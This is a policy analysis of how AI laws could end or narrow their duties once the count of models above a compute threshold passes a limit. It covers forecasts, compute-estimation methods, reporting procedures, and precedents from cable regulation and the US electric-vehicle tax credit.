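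This test was fairly easy because they had taken the ranges for their main inputs from 2017 to 2023, so the method partly reproduced the data used to build it. In four of the twelve cases, both the forecast and the true count were zero. The result for 2024 is a little more persuasive because they left that year's data out of the fit, except to set the size of the largest run. Their median estimate was 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI counted 24.

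The 2028 figures also depend on Kumar and Manning's judgement about how to weight the two growth rates. Weighting them equally raises the median for 10^26 from 81 to 101, while giving the faster rate only a tenth of the weight lowers it to 64.

### Epoch AI's projection and why it is higher

Epoch AI published its own projection a month later, working in the opposite direction. It first calculated the size of the largest training run from the cost of the computing cluster, the performance of the chips per dollar and the length of the run. It then projected how many notable models developers will publish each year and distributed them across sizes according to the pattern since 2010.

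The projection has three scenarios. The conservative and aggressive ones describe what Epoch considers plausible extremes.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models published in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | about 30 | 235 |
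| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | about 80 | 528 |

The forecast that Mondaq cited matches the median scenario, so it is probably this projection and not separate evidence.

The two studies' medians are close for the end of 2026, at 24 for Kumar and Manning and about 30 for Epoch AI, but a year later they are 47 and about 80. Different assumptions about growth probably explain much of the gap. In Epoch's median scenario, compute for the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. Kumar and Manning assume that total compute grows more slowly and that the share going to training falls in 2027, so their training compute grows by a factor of only about 3.1 that year. The studies also use different methods to divide compute among models, and neither isolates how much that contributes to the gap.

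Kumar and Manning's range isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Kumar and Manning varied all their inputs together to get an interval that should contain the true number nine times in ten if the inputs are right. Nobody has assigned a probability to Epoch AI's outer scenarios.

Epoch tested its method on years it had held back. With data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. An error of five is large if the limit is 20 models.

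Both studies probably undercount because they use the same database, which covers the largest models well but misses many smaller ones. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, of which only 156 were notable. It expects 10^26 FLOP to be an average size for a notable model by 2030, so a complete count could then be well above the projection. Kumar and Manning also point out a possible source of overcounting in their figures, which include models released only in countries such as China, and video generators that the European rules may not cover.

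Nobody appears to have published a newer full count that would show which study is closer. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has estimates above 10^26 for two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and labels the second estimate speculative. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4 was also above 10^26 and that GPT-5 was below it, which brings the total to three. That is the lower bound of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025. The low count could mean that the number of such models has grown slowly, or only that developers disclose too little for outsiders to find the others.

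### What limits of 20 and 50 would do

Suppose a clause takes effect when more than 20 models have ever exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast passes that limit by the end of 2026, and the low end of their interval passes it by the end of 2027. With a limit of 50, the median would pass it by the end of 2028, when the low end would still be at 45.

The same forecast gives a rough yearly count if we subtract each year's total from the next. The medians for 2025 to 2028 are then 7, 17, 23 and 34 new models, and the low figures are 3, 9, 15 and 18. (This is only an approximation, because the low end of a difference isn't the difference between two low ends.)

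| Limit above 10^26 FLOP | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 models in total | 2027 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 50 models in total | Not by 2028 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 20 new models in a year | Not by 2028 | 2027 | 2026 |
| 50 new models in a year | Not by 2028 | Not by 2028 | 2028 |

A law passed in 2026 with a cumulative limit of 20 would probably lapse before its first full year was over. A yearly limit of 20 is much less predictable, since it could be reached almost at once or not within the forecast period.

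Counting only models still in service would make little difference at first. If every model stays in service for two years, the median count is 24 at the end of 2026, 40 at the end of 2027 and 57 at the end of 2028, so it passes both limits in the same years as the running total.

The date for the limit of 50 is also less certain than it looks in the table. With equal weights on the two growth rates, Kumar and Manning's median passes 50 in 2027, and so does Epoch AI's median scenario.

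Limits of 20 and 50 are both far too low at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the EU AI Act and Anthropic's framework use. The running total passed 20 in 2024, and even the low end of the forecast passes 50 by the end of 2026. If a drafter copied a limit from a bill with a 10^26 threshold into one with a 10^25 threshold, the law could lapse the first time the count was taken.

### Justifying a number

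A limit needs a reason for being, say, 20 rather than 25. One possible reason is the number of cases the agency can handle. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require each developer to publish a risk report every six months, plus documentation for each new model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones. Suppose an agency has 30 analysts, reviewing one developer's two risk reports takes an analyst a year, and reviewing one new model takes three months. If each developer releases two such models a year, reviewing its work takes one and a half analysts. The agency can then handle 20 developers, or 40 new models a year.

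The staffing figures are invented, but the example shows why the unit matters. If the limit of 40 were a running total, Kumar and Manning's median for 10^26 would pass it in 2027. Developers would release only about 23 new models that year, enough to occupy 17 analysts. The rule would lapse to prevent overwork even though the other 13 analysts had nothing to do.

Capacity also depends on how much the legislature will fund. Kumar and Manning list hiring more regulators and reducing the duties on less risky models as alternatives to excluding models. A limit set for 30 analysts no longer makes sense after the budget has doubled, so the bill should state the staffing it assumes.

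The drafter can instead start from the number of companies that legislators meant to regulate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in its proposed reporting rule. That figure included owners of large computing clusters, and no developer had officially reported a 10^26 model at the time, so most of the companies counted were probably cluster owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

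If legislators intend a law to cover ten companies, the limit has to be well above ten, or one or two new entrants would end the law. Twice the original number seems a reasonable choice. It is still arbitrary, but a legislator can defend it as the point where the law covers twice as many companies as intended. The bill should record the starting number and how the drafters arrived at it. This reasoning only works for a count of developers, since legislators rarely have a list of models in mind.

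### Size tests keep the count down

A test of company size, like the one in Anthropic's framework ($500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending), slows growth in the number of developers covered. In the earlier example, four developers are above 10^25 FLOP at the start and ten are three years later. Suppose the largest spends $8 billion a year on AI research, each of the others spends half as much as the one ranked just above it, and none of the smaller ones qualifies on revenue. Three developers pass the spending test at the start. If all the budgets grow by 50 percent a year, five pass after three years. If budgets stay flat, the number stays at three, however cheap computation becomes. A limit of 20 developers might then never be reached, and the drafter could reasonably leave the trigger out.

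A test based on the cost of a single model does much less to limit how many models a rule covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that legislators amended SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, to add a requirement that a covered model cost at least $100 million in compute. Such a test raises the effective compute threshold only as fast as chips improve. Epoch AI expects a dollar to buy about 1.3 times as much computation each year, or 2.2 times as much after three years. In its median scenario, the largest training run grows almost a hundredfold over those three years.

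*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions two other measures. Counting employees would spare companies that lack the staff to comply, but a small, well-funded laboratory could train a very large model and remain exempt. Counting commercial users would identify the models that many businesses depend on, but only after their release.

Companies can also work around money tests. A company that includes a chatbot in an office-software subscription has some freedom to decide how much of the price counts as AI revenue. The spending test limits this, because a company can't easily train frontier models on a small research budget. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by using total revenue.

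If a law has two groups of developers, it should specify that a trigger ending a duty counts only the developers who have that duty. Under SB 53, according to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments. Suppose a trigger counted all frontier developers and ended the duty to publish a framework once there were more than 20. With 18 small developers and three large ones, the count would be 21, and the large ones would no longer have to publish a framework, even though the 18 small ones never had to.

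## Establishing the count

A developer normally knows whether it has passed a compute threshold, because it planned the training run and paid for it. Everyone else has to work it out from what the developer has published, which is very little for most closed models.

### Calculating training compute

For a language model, the simplest calculation uses the number of parameters, *P*, and the number of tokens, *D*, which are the fragments of text the model trains on:

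*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

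The other calculation starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* is how many seconds they ran, *H* is the most operations each chip can do per second, and *U* is the fraction of that maximum the chips achieved. Outsiders rarely know *U*. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database, uses the example of iGPT-L, an image model that took roughly 2,500 days to train on one V100 chip. Training took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP if the chip achieved 30 percent of its maximum, and 1.35 × 10^22 if it achieved 50 percent. Epoch considers both percentages typical of large runs.

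When a developer publishes neither set of figures, the remaining option is to infer training compute from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI uses models whose training compute is known to fit a curve for each benchmark, showing how scores rise with compute. It then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median.

To test the method, Epoch left out models with known compute and estimated them as if they were unknown. These are four of the results:

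| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough for studying trends, but a coverage count depends on whether each model is above or below a threshold. For example, the method put Qwen-2.5 72B above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP when it was actually below.

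Someone who relies only on benchmark scores can also underestimate a model's compute. Grok 4 scores slightly lower than GPT-5 but probably used several times as much compute.

### Thirty-three models, or fifty-five

Epoch AI compiled its mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by reviewing recent releases from companies with enough chips to train one, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also searched benchmark leaderboards, two of them focused on Chinese models, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

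Besides the 33 models on the list, Epoch found another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

Suppose a European law lapsed once more than 40 models had passed 10^25 FLOP. At a count of 33, the law would continue. But if eight of the 22 doubtful models were above that threshold, the count would be 41 and the law would have lapsed.

The count could also be too high. Epoch labels ten of the 33 entries speculative, and eight of those have no compute figure. It included OpenAI's o1 and o3 because they were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and OpenAI had enough hardware. It included the video generators Sora and Veo 2 because people preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. These judgements are sensible for a research database, but a company that the count would hurt could easily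 challenge them in court. The count would be 23 if all ten speculative entries were wrong and none of the 22 belonged on the list, and 55 if all ten were right and all 22 belonged.

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP has the same problem with fewer models. Epoch thinks Anthropic probably trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. A lower threshold doesn't solve this. The Stack reported in 2025 that Epoch had identified 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and thought another 126 might be above it.

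A count of developers is less fragile, because OpenAI has eight models on the list and would still be included if only one of them were above the threshold. But Aramco and Huawei have only one model each on the list, and Epoch estimates both at 1.1 × 10^25.

### Closed models released in 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI's published list still dated from mid-2025, and there seem to be no well-documented public estimates for the closed frontier models released in 2026. As of September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in AI* (2026), which Epoch AI updated on November 5, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September. Either growth slowed sharply or, more likely, developers passed Grok 4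 without disclosing enough for anyone to say so. People do post guesses online, but a law's expiry should not depend on them.

Training compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models, because anyone can count their parameters and many developers also publish the amount of training data. A trigger that relied on public information would therefore tend to count open-weight models and miss closed ones. The largest closed developers could stay out of the count by not publishing any information about their models.

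Estimates of a company's total computing power don't solve this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a tool that estimates the total for five leading developers, but these companies use their computing power for research and serving customers as well as for training. In a separate study of three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the compute for research and development.

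### The cable television precedent

The Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984 is an example of an American statute that depends on a count but does not settle where the data come from. Under a test that became known as "70/70", the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would gain the power to make additional rules to promote diversity of information sources once two conditions were met. Cable systems with at least 36 channels had to be available to 70 percent of American households, and 70 percent of the households with access had to subscribe.

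In November 2007, FCC chairman Kevin Martin wanted the agency to find that cable had passed the test. He relied on a trade publisher's figures, which put the second share just above 70 percent. Other industry data put it lower, and the cable companies objected. A majority of the five commissioners would not support the finding, and the FCC ordered cable operators to submit subscriber data instead.

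The second share was easy to dispute because nobody knew its denominator exactly. In an invented example, 66 million subscribers among 92 million households with access make up a share of 71.7 percent. If 96 million households actually have access, the share is 68.8 percent, and the regulator gains no new power.

A coverage trigger works in the opposite direction, since passing the limit removes obligations, but the dispute would be much the same. One side would cite a source listing 21 developers and the other a source listing 19, and each would have chosen its source knowing the result. The FCC asked for mandatory data only after the dispute had begun. A drafter can require such data from the start and make it the only evidence accepted.

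### What to include in the total

Mandatory reports give a reliable count only if developers all add up their compute the same way. The European Commission has written the most detailed rules for this so far. Its guidelines are not binding, but they set out how it interprets the AI Act when enforcing it. They were published on 18 July 2025, but Mayer Brown (2026) gives 18 July 2026 as the publication date of guidelines on the same subject. The later date may be an error or may refer to a newer edition, so drafters should check before copying anything.

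The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments that only taught the researchers something, and calculations repeated to save memory.

**Reinforcement learning.** After pre-training, developers often have a model attempt many tasks and then adjust it to favour the attempts that succeeded. The Commission's counting rules do not mention this method, but they include any computation that directly updates the parameters. The computation used to generate the attempts should probably count too, since the attempts resemble synthetic training data.

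Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that American rules count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant gain in performance at about that level. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tunes it with 1.2 × 10^25, or 13 percent of the original. The total is 1.02 × 10^26 under the Commission's approach, which is above the American threshold, and 9 × 10^25 under theirs, which is below it.

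If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't count compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so a developer close to the threshold could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes how a company could exploit such a rule by training a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, never offering it in Europe, and selling a nearly equal student trained with less compute. He adds that this might fail, since the AI Act also allows regulators to classify a model by its capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos would account for developers saving up to a factor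 of ten in compute by reusing a model this way, so a student trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could count as 2 × 10^26.

Covering distilled models is meant to stop developers from escaping a rule. But in a law that expires once it covers too many models, each distilled model would also add to the count and bring expiry closer. The drafter should therefore settle the counting rules before choosing the limit.

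Anyone can merge two open-weight models by combining their parameters, at almost no cost. The European Commission adds up the training compute of both, so merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP gives one of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. A count of models should therefore include a merged model only if it has had a minimum amount of new training, as it does for fine-tuned versions.

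Harned raises the related case of a "mixture of agents", in which several models work on each other's answers. Researchers combined six open models this way and beat GPT-4o on one benchmark. But they didn't train a new model, so the count doesn't increase.

**Inference compute.** Inference means running a finished model, and many models give better answers if they run for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount of inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and they want thresholds to account for this. That may help in deciding which models are dangerous, but it's a bad basis for a count because the amount of inference varies by request. A model would have no single total, and it could cross the threshold because a customer paid for a longer answer.

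**Unreleased models.** The AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market. The Commission treats a model that the developer uses only internally as being on the market if it is used for processes essential to a product or service for others. A model used only for research before release is not covered. The count should include the same models as the obligations, so if a law regulates internal models, the count has to include them. Only the developers can reveal that these models exist.

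**Later versions.** The Commission counts everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as a single model, regardless of how much further training the developer does. A European count could therefore be lower than Epoch's. If o1 came from the same pre-training run as GPT-4o, for example, the Commission would count one model where Epoch lists two. The one-third rule described in the previous section applies when a different company modifies the model.

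### A workable procedure

With the June and January dates from the specimen clause, the procedure could run like this:

1. Any developer that has trained a model with more than half the threshold, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP for an American law, reports it confidentially to the agency. The report gives the total, the method of calculation, and the figures behind it.
2. The count covers models whose training passed the threshold by June 30. Reports are due by July 31.
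3. The agency checks the reports that could change the outcome.
4. By September 30, the agency publishes the count and the names of the developers in it, but not their compute figures.
5. If the count exceeds the limit, the obligations lapse or narrow on January 1.

Europe's two-week notification rule already resembles the first step in establishing the count. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run starts. In the notification, providers give the estimate to two significant figures and explain their method.

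The reporting line has to be lower than the threshold because estimates are uncertain. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent either way, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^26. If it reported only when it believed it was above 10^26, the agency would never hear of the model.

In an audit, the agency can compare the two calculations described earlier. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its parameters and data, but according to its records, 50,000 H100 chips worked on the run for 90 days. At the peak speed the Commission uses for that chip and 40 percent utilisation, those chips would have performed about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer then has to explain the difference. There may be a good reason for it, such as a failed run that the developer discarded, so the auditor needs a record of each job as well as the total for the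 cluster.

The agency does not need to conduct audits often. If the limit is 20 developers and the reports show 12, a borderline case makes no difference. If they show 19 or 20, the agency should check every developer whose largest run is within 30 percent of the threshold, because one or two of them will decide the result.

The law also has to punish overstatement. A developer slightly above the threshold would usually prefer to report a lower number, but when the count has reached the limit of 20, a developer slightly below the threshold can end everyone's obligations by reporting a higher one. It would gain little from this itself unless it expected to cross the threshold soon, but a larger company might reward it for overstating.

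Some developers may also fail to report. Suppose 19 developers report runs above the threshold and two others, which probably have such runs, file nothing. If the agency presumes that both are above the threshold, the count is 21 and the law lapses, so the two companies have ended the law by failing to comply with it. The safer rule is that a missing report never raises the count. The companies that failed to file should still have all the duties of a covered developer until they prove they are below the threshold. European law is similar in that the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk when its provider failed to notify, and can fine the provider.

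An honest developer may also lack a figure, such as when it built on another company's model. If a company modifies a systemic-risk model and can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the Commission's default is to compare the company's own training compute with one-third of the 10^25 threshold. A default like this will sometimes be wrong, but everyone can apply it in the same way.

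An agency might also fail to publish the count at all, which needs a remedy of its own.

### What the procedure costs

The paperwork would probably take little work, because a developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run already knows how many chips it used and for how long. Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Competitors can learn about a company's budget and methods from the size of a run, and the agency would hold these figures for the whole industry. Publishing only the names reduces the harm, but outsiders then have to trust the agency's arithmetic. A court or an independent auditor should be able to see the underlying reports.

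The procedure also creates a reporting duty for companies that would otherwise have none. For example, a developer with a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is outside the American laws but would have to file a report under this procedure.

The reporting duty also has to last longer than at least some of the obligations it helps to end. If every duty ended on January 1, developers could destroy their records before anyone had checked the June count. If the obligations lapse permanently, another year of record-keeping should be enough. If they can return when the count falls, or if they narrow to the few developers with the most compute, reporting has to continue for as long as the law does, because the agency can't rank developers without their figures.

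A coverage trigger makes most sense in a law with expensive duties, such as the annual independent audits in Illinois. It makes little sense in a law that only requires developers to notify the government of large training runs. The agency would need nearly the same notifications to know when to stop asking for them, so an expiry date would be simpler.

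## Deciding what lapses when the limit is passed

Once the published count exceeds the limit, the law must end every obligation, raise the threshold, cover only the largest models, or remove some duties and keep the rest. The drafter's choice matters most for the largest developers, because they are usually the reason the law exists.

### Four responses

The trigger takes effect when *N*(*T*), the number of models above the compute threshold *T*, exceeds the coverage limit *L*.

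A full lapse ends all the obligations for everyone, so the number of covered models falls from *N*(*T*) to zero.

A step multiplies the threshold by a factor *s* that the law fixes in advance:

new threshold = *s* × *T*

If *s* is 10, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP becomes 10^27, and no duties apply any longer to models between the two. The limit then applies to the new threshold, which can rise again in the same way.

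A top-*k* threshold puts the line at the training compute of the *k*-th largest model, *C*ₖ. A top-20 rule therefore covers 20 models, however large they are. It needs a floor, because if only eight models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, a plain top-20 rule would also cover 12 smaller ones:

new threshold = the larger of 10^26 and *C*₂₀

With this floor the law needs no separate trigger, since the formula changes nothing until a twenty-first model crosses 10^26.

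The remaining response keeps the threshold and removes some of the duties. Its effect on the agency is easiest to see as a sum. If *n*ᵢ models have duty *i*, and reviewing that duty takes *w*ᵢ weeks per model, the agency's workload is

*W* = Σ *n*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ

A lapse sets every *n*ᵢ to zero. Removing duties lets the drafter cut the expensive terms and leave the others alone.

### The same limit under each response, 2026 to 2028

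This example uses a limit of 20 models above 10^26 FLOP, counted as a running total at the end of each year, and assumes that the real numbers follow Kumar and Manning's median forecast. The total reaches 24 at the end of 2026, which triggers the change. The real date could be later, because far fewer such models are publicly known. For simplicity, the example also assumes that the change happens at once.

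| Response | Covered, end of 2026 | Covered, end of 2027 | Covered, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Full lapse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tenfold step | 2 | 10 | 27, then 3 after a second step |
| Top 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Some duties removed | 24 | 47 | 81 |

The full lapse releases the two models above 10^27 FLOP along with the 22 smaller ones. By the end of 2028, three models are forecast to exceed 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the legislators' threshold, and none of them would have duties under this law.

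Raising the threshold tenfold keeps the largest models covered but sharply reduces the number covered at first. Kumar and Manning's 90 percent interval for the number of models above 10^27 at the end of 2026 runs from zero to five. If there were none, the rule would cover nothing until somebody trained a larger model. A drafter can prevent this by postponing any increase that would leave fewer than, say, five models covered.

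The timing of the second step depends on how fast compute grows. If Kumar and Manning's two growth rates get equal weight, the first step leaves four models at the end of 2026, and the count rises to 17 a year later and 41 the year after that. If the faster rate gets a tenth of the weight, the count doesn't pass 20 until the end of 2027. The first step then leaves four models, and the count rises to 15 a year later, so there is no second step by 2028.

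Raising the threshold in smaller steps would leave more models covered after each change. Kumar and Manning give no forecast for 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, half an order of magnitude above the original threshold, but we can estimate one by assuming that each half step reduces the count by the same proportion. About seven models would be above that threshold at the end of 2026, and 22 a year later. A second half step would then leave ten, and a third, at the end of 2028, would leave about nine. The law would change three times instead of twice, but it would never cover as few as two or three models.

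The top-20 rule has the steadiest total, but it makes each developer's status depend on its rivals. By the same kind of estimate, the threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, 3.6 × 10^26 a year later and 1.4 × 10^27 at the end of 2028. A developer whose largest model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have duties at the end of 2026 but none a year later. It can calculate its own compute before a training run, but it can't know what the threshold will be when the run finishes.

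Small errors in compute estimates also matter more under this rule. At the end of 2027, about nine models would be within 30 percent of the line, the margin of error the European Commission accepts for such estimates. The agency would have to audit all nine to know which ones the law covered.

Removing duties loses the least protection, if the drafter picks the right ones. Of the burdensome duties discussed earlier, the search for capabilities that no previous model had is the safest to limit to frontier models as the frontier advances. Suppose that, per model, reviewing the developer's search takes ten weeks and reviewing everything else takes two (both figures are invented). The forecast implies about 23 new models above 10^26 in 2027, which would take 276 weeks to review. If only the eight above 10^27 need a search, the total falls to 126 weeks. It rises to 238 in 2028, because 17 of that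 year's 34 new models are above 10^27.

A combination is therefore probably best for most bills. The threshold for the search duty would rise in half steps, while the threshold for security, incident reporting and testing for known dangers would stay at 10^26 until evidence about the hazard justified ending those duties. The agency would still have to oversee a growing number of models, so a legislature unwilling to pay for more staff will find this option unattractive.

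### The electric-vehicle tax credit

No known AI law has tried any of these responses, but for more than a decade American tax law had a phase-out based on a count. Congress created a tax credit for buyers of plug-in electric vehicles in 2008 and rewrote it in 2009. The credit was worth up to $7,500 per vehicle, and it began to phase out for each manufacturer's vehicles once that manufacturer had sold 200,000 of them in the United States after 2009.

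The U.S. Code's *New qualified plug-in electric drive motor vehicles* (2020) sets out the schedule. Buyers kept the full credit during the quarter in which the manufacturer reached the limit and the quarter after that. They then received 50 percent for two quarters, 25 percent for two more, and nothing afterwards. For the first two manufacturers, this meant:

| Credit | Tesla | General Motors |
|---|---|---|
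| $7,500 | Until December 2018 | Until March 2019 |
| $3,750 | January to June 2019 | April to September 2019 |
| $1,875 | July to December 2019 | October 2019 to March 2020 |
| $0 | From January 2020 | From April 2020 |

Manufacturers supplied the count in quarterly sales reports to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the IRS's *30D manufacturer FAQs*, they reported only sales in which title to the vehicle passed for the first time under state law. A dealer's demonstration car counted if the dealer took title to it. Every vehicle in the count therefore had a dated transfer of title, and training compute has no comparable legal event.

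The IRS could apply the phase-out schedule without deciding whether the electric-vehicle market was mature. Its notice *Phase-out of Credit for New Qualified Plug-in Electric Drive Motor Vehicles* (2018) cites Tesla's own reports, which showed that the company reached the limit in the quarter ending September 30, 2018, and then applies the schedule. General Motors reached the limit in November 2018, according to *Roadblock or Accelerator?* (Lohawala, 2023), a study of the credit by an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future. Toyota was third, in the second quarter of 2022, according to the news site InsideEVs.

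Tesla made its 200,000th sale in July 2018. If that sale had come in late June, the phase-out would have started three months earlier. The later date raised the credit by $3,750 per car in the last quarter of 2018 and by $1,875 per car in each of two quarters of 2019. If Tesla sold a steady 40,000 cars a quarter in the United States (an invented figure), the extra credits would total $300 million. The credits went to buyers, but a company with market power can keep part of the benefit by charging more.

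Fortune's *Tesla Buyers Hear Clock Ticking as $7,500 Credit Phases Out* (2018) reported that the analyst Gene Munster suspected a deliberate delay. Tesla had sent more cars to Canada in the second quarter, and 15,058 cars were still on their way to customers when it ended (Tesla, 2018). Tesla attributed the large number of Model 3s in transit to a sharp rise in production late in the quarter. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, denied any intentional slowdown and said in an interview that he wasn't tracking the number.

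There are innocent explanations for much of this. Green Car Reports noted that Tesla also had reason to hurry cars to Ontario, where the leading candidate in a June election planned to cut a generous rebate. And at the end of September, when Tesla could no longer gain from a delay, it had over three times as many cars in transit as at the end of December, according to comparisons in Fortune (2019). Tesla had a clear incentive to delay deliveries, but the evidence that it did so because of that incentive is only circumstantial. Musk did say that Tesla had not paid to expedite deliveries at the end of the quarter, so a company in this position may be able to benefit simply by not rushing.

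Lohawala studied the incentive with a model of the American car market, estimated from sales in 30 states between 2011 and 2017. In her simplest example, a monopolist sells 90 cars in the first period if the subsidy ends on a fixed date. If the subsidy has a quota of 60 cars, the monopolist stops at 60 so that the next period's buyers also get the subsidy. In the full model, quotas for each manufacturer led to up to 18 percent fewer electric-vehicle sales than deadlines did, for the same government spending. These results are simulated because only two manufacturers had lost the credit by then.

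The limit also had awkward effects on competition. Lohawala describes it as a copy of an earlier hybrid-car credit's cap of 60,000 per manufacturer, which Congress allegedly designed to stop Toyota and Honda from benefiting more than American companies. But the first two companies to lose the electric-vehicle credit were American, and they complained that newer rivals could still offer it.

Congress removed the limit in the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022. The change applied from 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *What to Know About EV Tax Credits in Biden's New Climate Law* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act of 2022* says that qualifying cars from Tesla and General Motors became eligible again, and that the new credit was due to end on December 31, 2032. But in July 2025 Congress repealed the credit for any vehicle acquired after September 30 of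 that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Vehicle Tax Credit Transfers to Car Dealers*.

The credit shows that a limit triggered automatically by a count can work for years if the units are easy to define and companies have to report them. But AI legislators should not copy its per-company limit, because a rule that released every developer after its tenth large model would release the most experienced frontier developers first. Norway's 2012 plan is a closer match. It called for withdrawing electric vehicle incentives after 2018 or once the country had 50,000 electric vehicles in total. Norway reached that number early in 2015 and later extended the incentives, according to Lohawala.

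### Avoiding sudden and repeated changes

A count that hovers around the limit can switch obligations on and off every year. Setting a lower limit for switching them back on prevents this, much as a thermostat waits for a room to cool by a degree or two before restarting the heating. The obligations end when the count goes above the upper limit, return when it goes below the lower one, and otherwise stay as they were the year before. Here is an invented series of yearly counts:

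| Year | New models | With one limit of 20 | Off above 20, on below 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | On | On |
| 2 | 21 | Off | Off |
| 3 | 20 | On | Off |
| 4 | 22 | Off | Off |
| 5 | 17 | On | Off |
| 6 | 13 | On | On |

The law changes four times in six years with one limit and twice with two. A law that uses a running total doesn't need a lower limit, because the total never falls.

The law can also require two consecutive counts above the limit. This protects against one unusual year, but less well against counting errors, because the same doubtful models may appear in both counts. It also delays the response by a year, during which the median forecast in the earlier example grows from 24 models to 47.

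Companies also need notice, and the tax credit shows that a statutory delay doesn't guarantee much of it. Congress left at least one full quarter between the 200,000th sale and the first cut, but the IRS (2018) announced Tesla's phase-out on December 14, only 18 days before the credit halved. Tesla had told its customers in July. The IRS's *Plug-in electric vehicle manufacturer crosses 200,000 sold threshold* (2019) came out on March 26, six days before the cut for General Motors. In an AI law, the notice period should start when the agency publishes the count, or by a fixed date if publication is late.

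A payment is easy to cut in stages, for example from $7,500 to $3,750, but duties are harder to reduce this way. Some can be made less frequent before they end. An annual audit can be required every two years instead, and a report due every six months can become yearly. A security duty has to be either kept or dropped, because a company can't usefully protect a model's parameters against theft only in part.

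When people can see a change coming, they act differently beforehand. Fortune reported that some buyers moved their purchases up to late 2018 because Tesla's tax credit was about to be halved. AI developers would instead delay a release until the obligations had ended. The law can remove most of the benefit of waiting by imposing its testing duties on the day a training run crosses the threshold and keeping them in force for that model, no matter when the developer releases it.

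Whether obligations should return when the count falls back below the limit depends on why the law had a limit. If the limit protected a small agency from overload, the obligations should return, because the agency can manage the work again. They should not return if the limit marked the point at which a capability had spread too widely to control, because people keep their copies of open-weight models after the developer has left the business. When obligations return, companies may have to rebuild compliance teams they disbanded, in addition to reporting again.

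A permanent lapse avoids those problems, but a single inaccurate count could then end the obligations for good, which gives a company more reason to manipulate the count. One compromise is to suspend the obligations after the first count above the limit and repeal them only if the next two counts are above it too.

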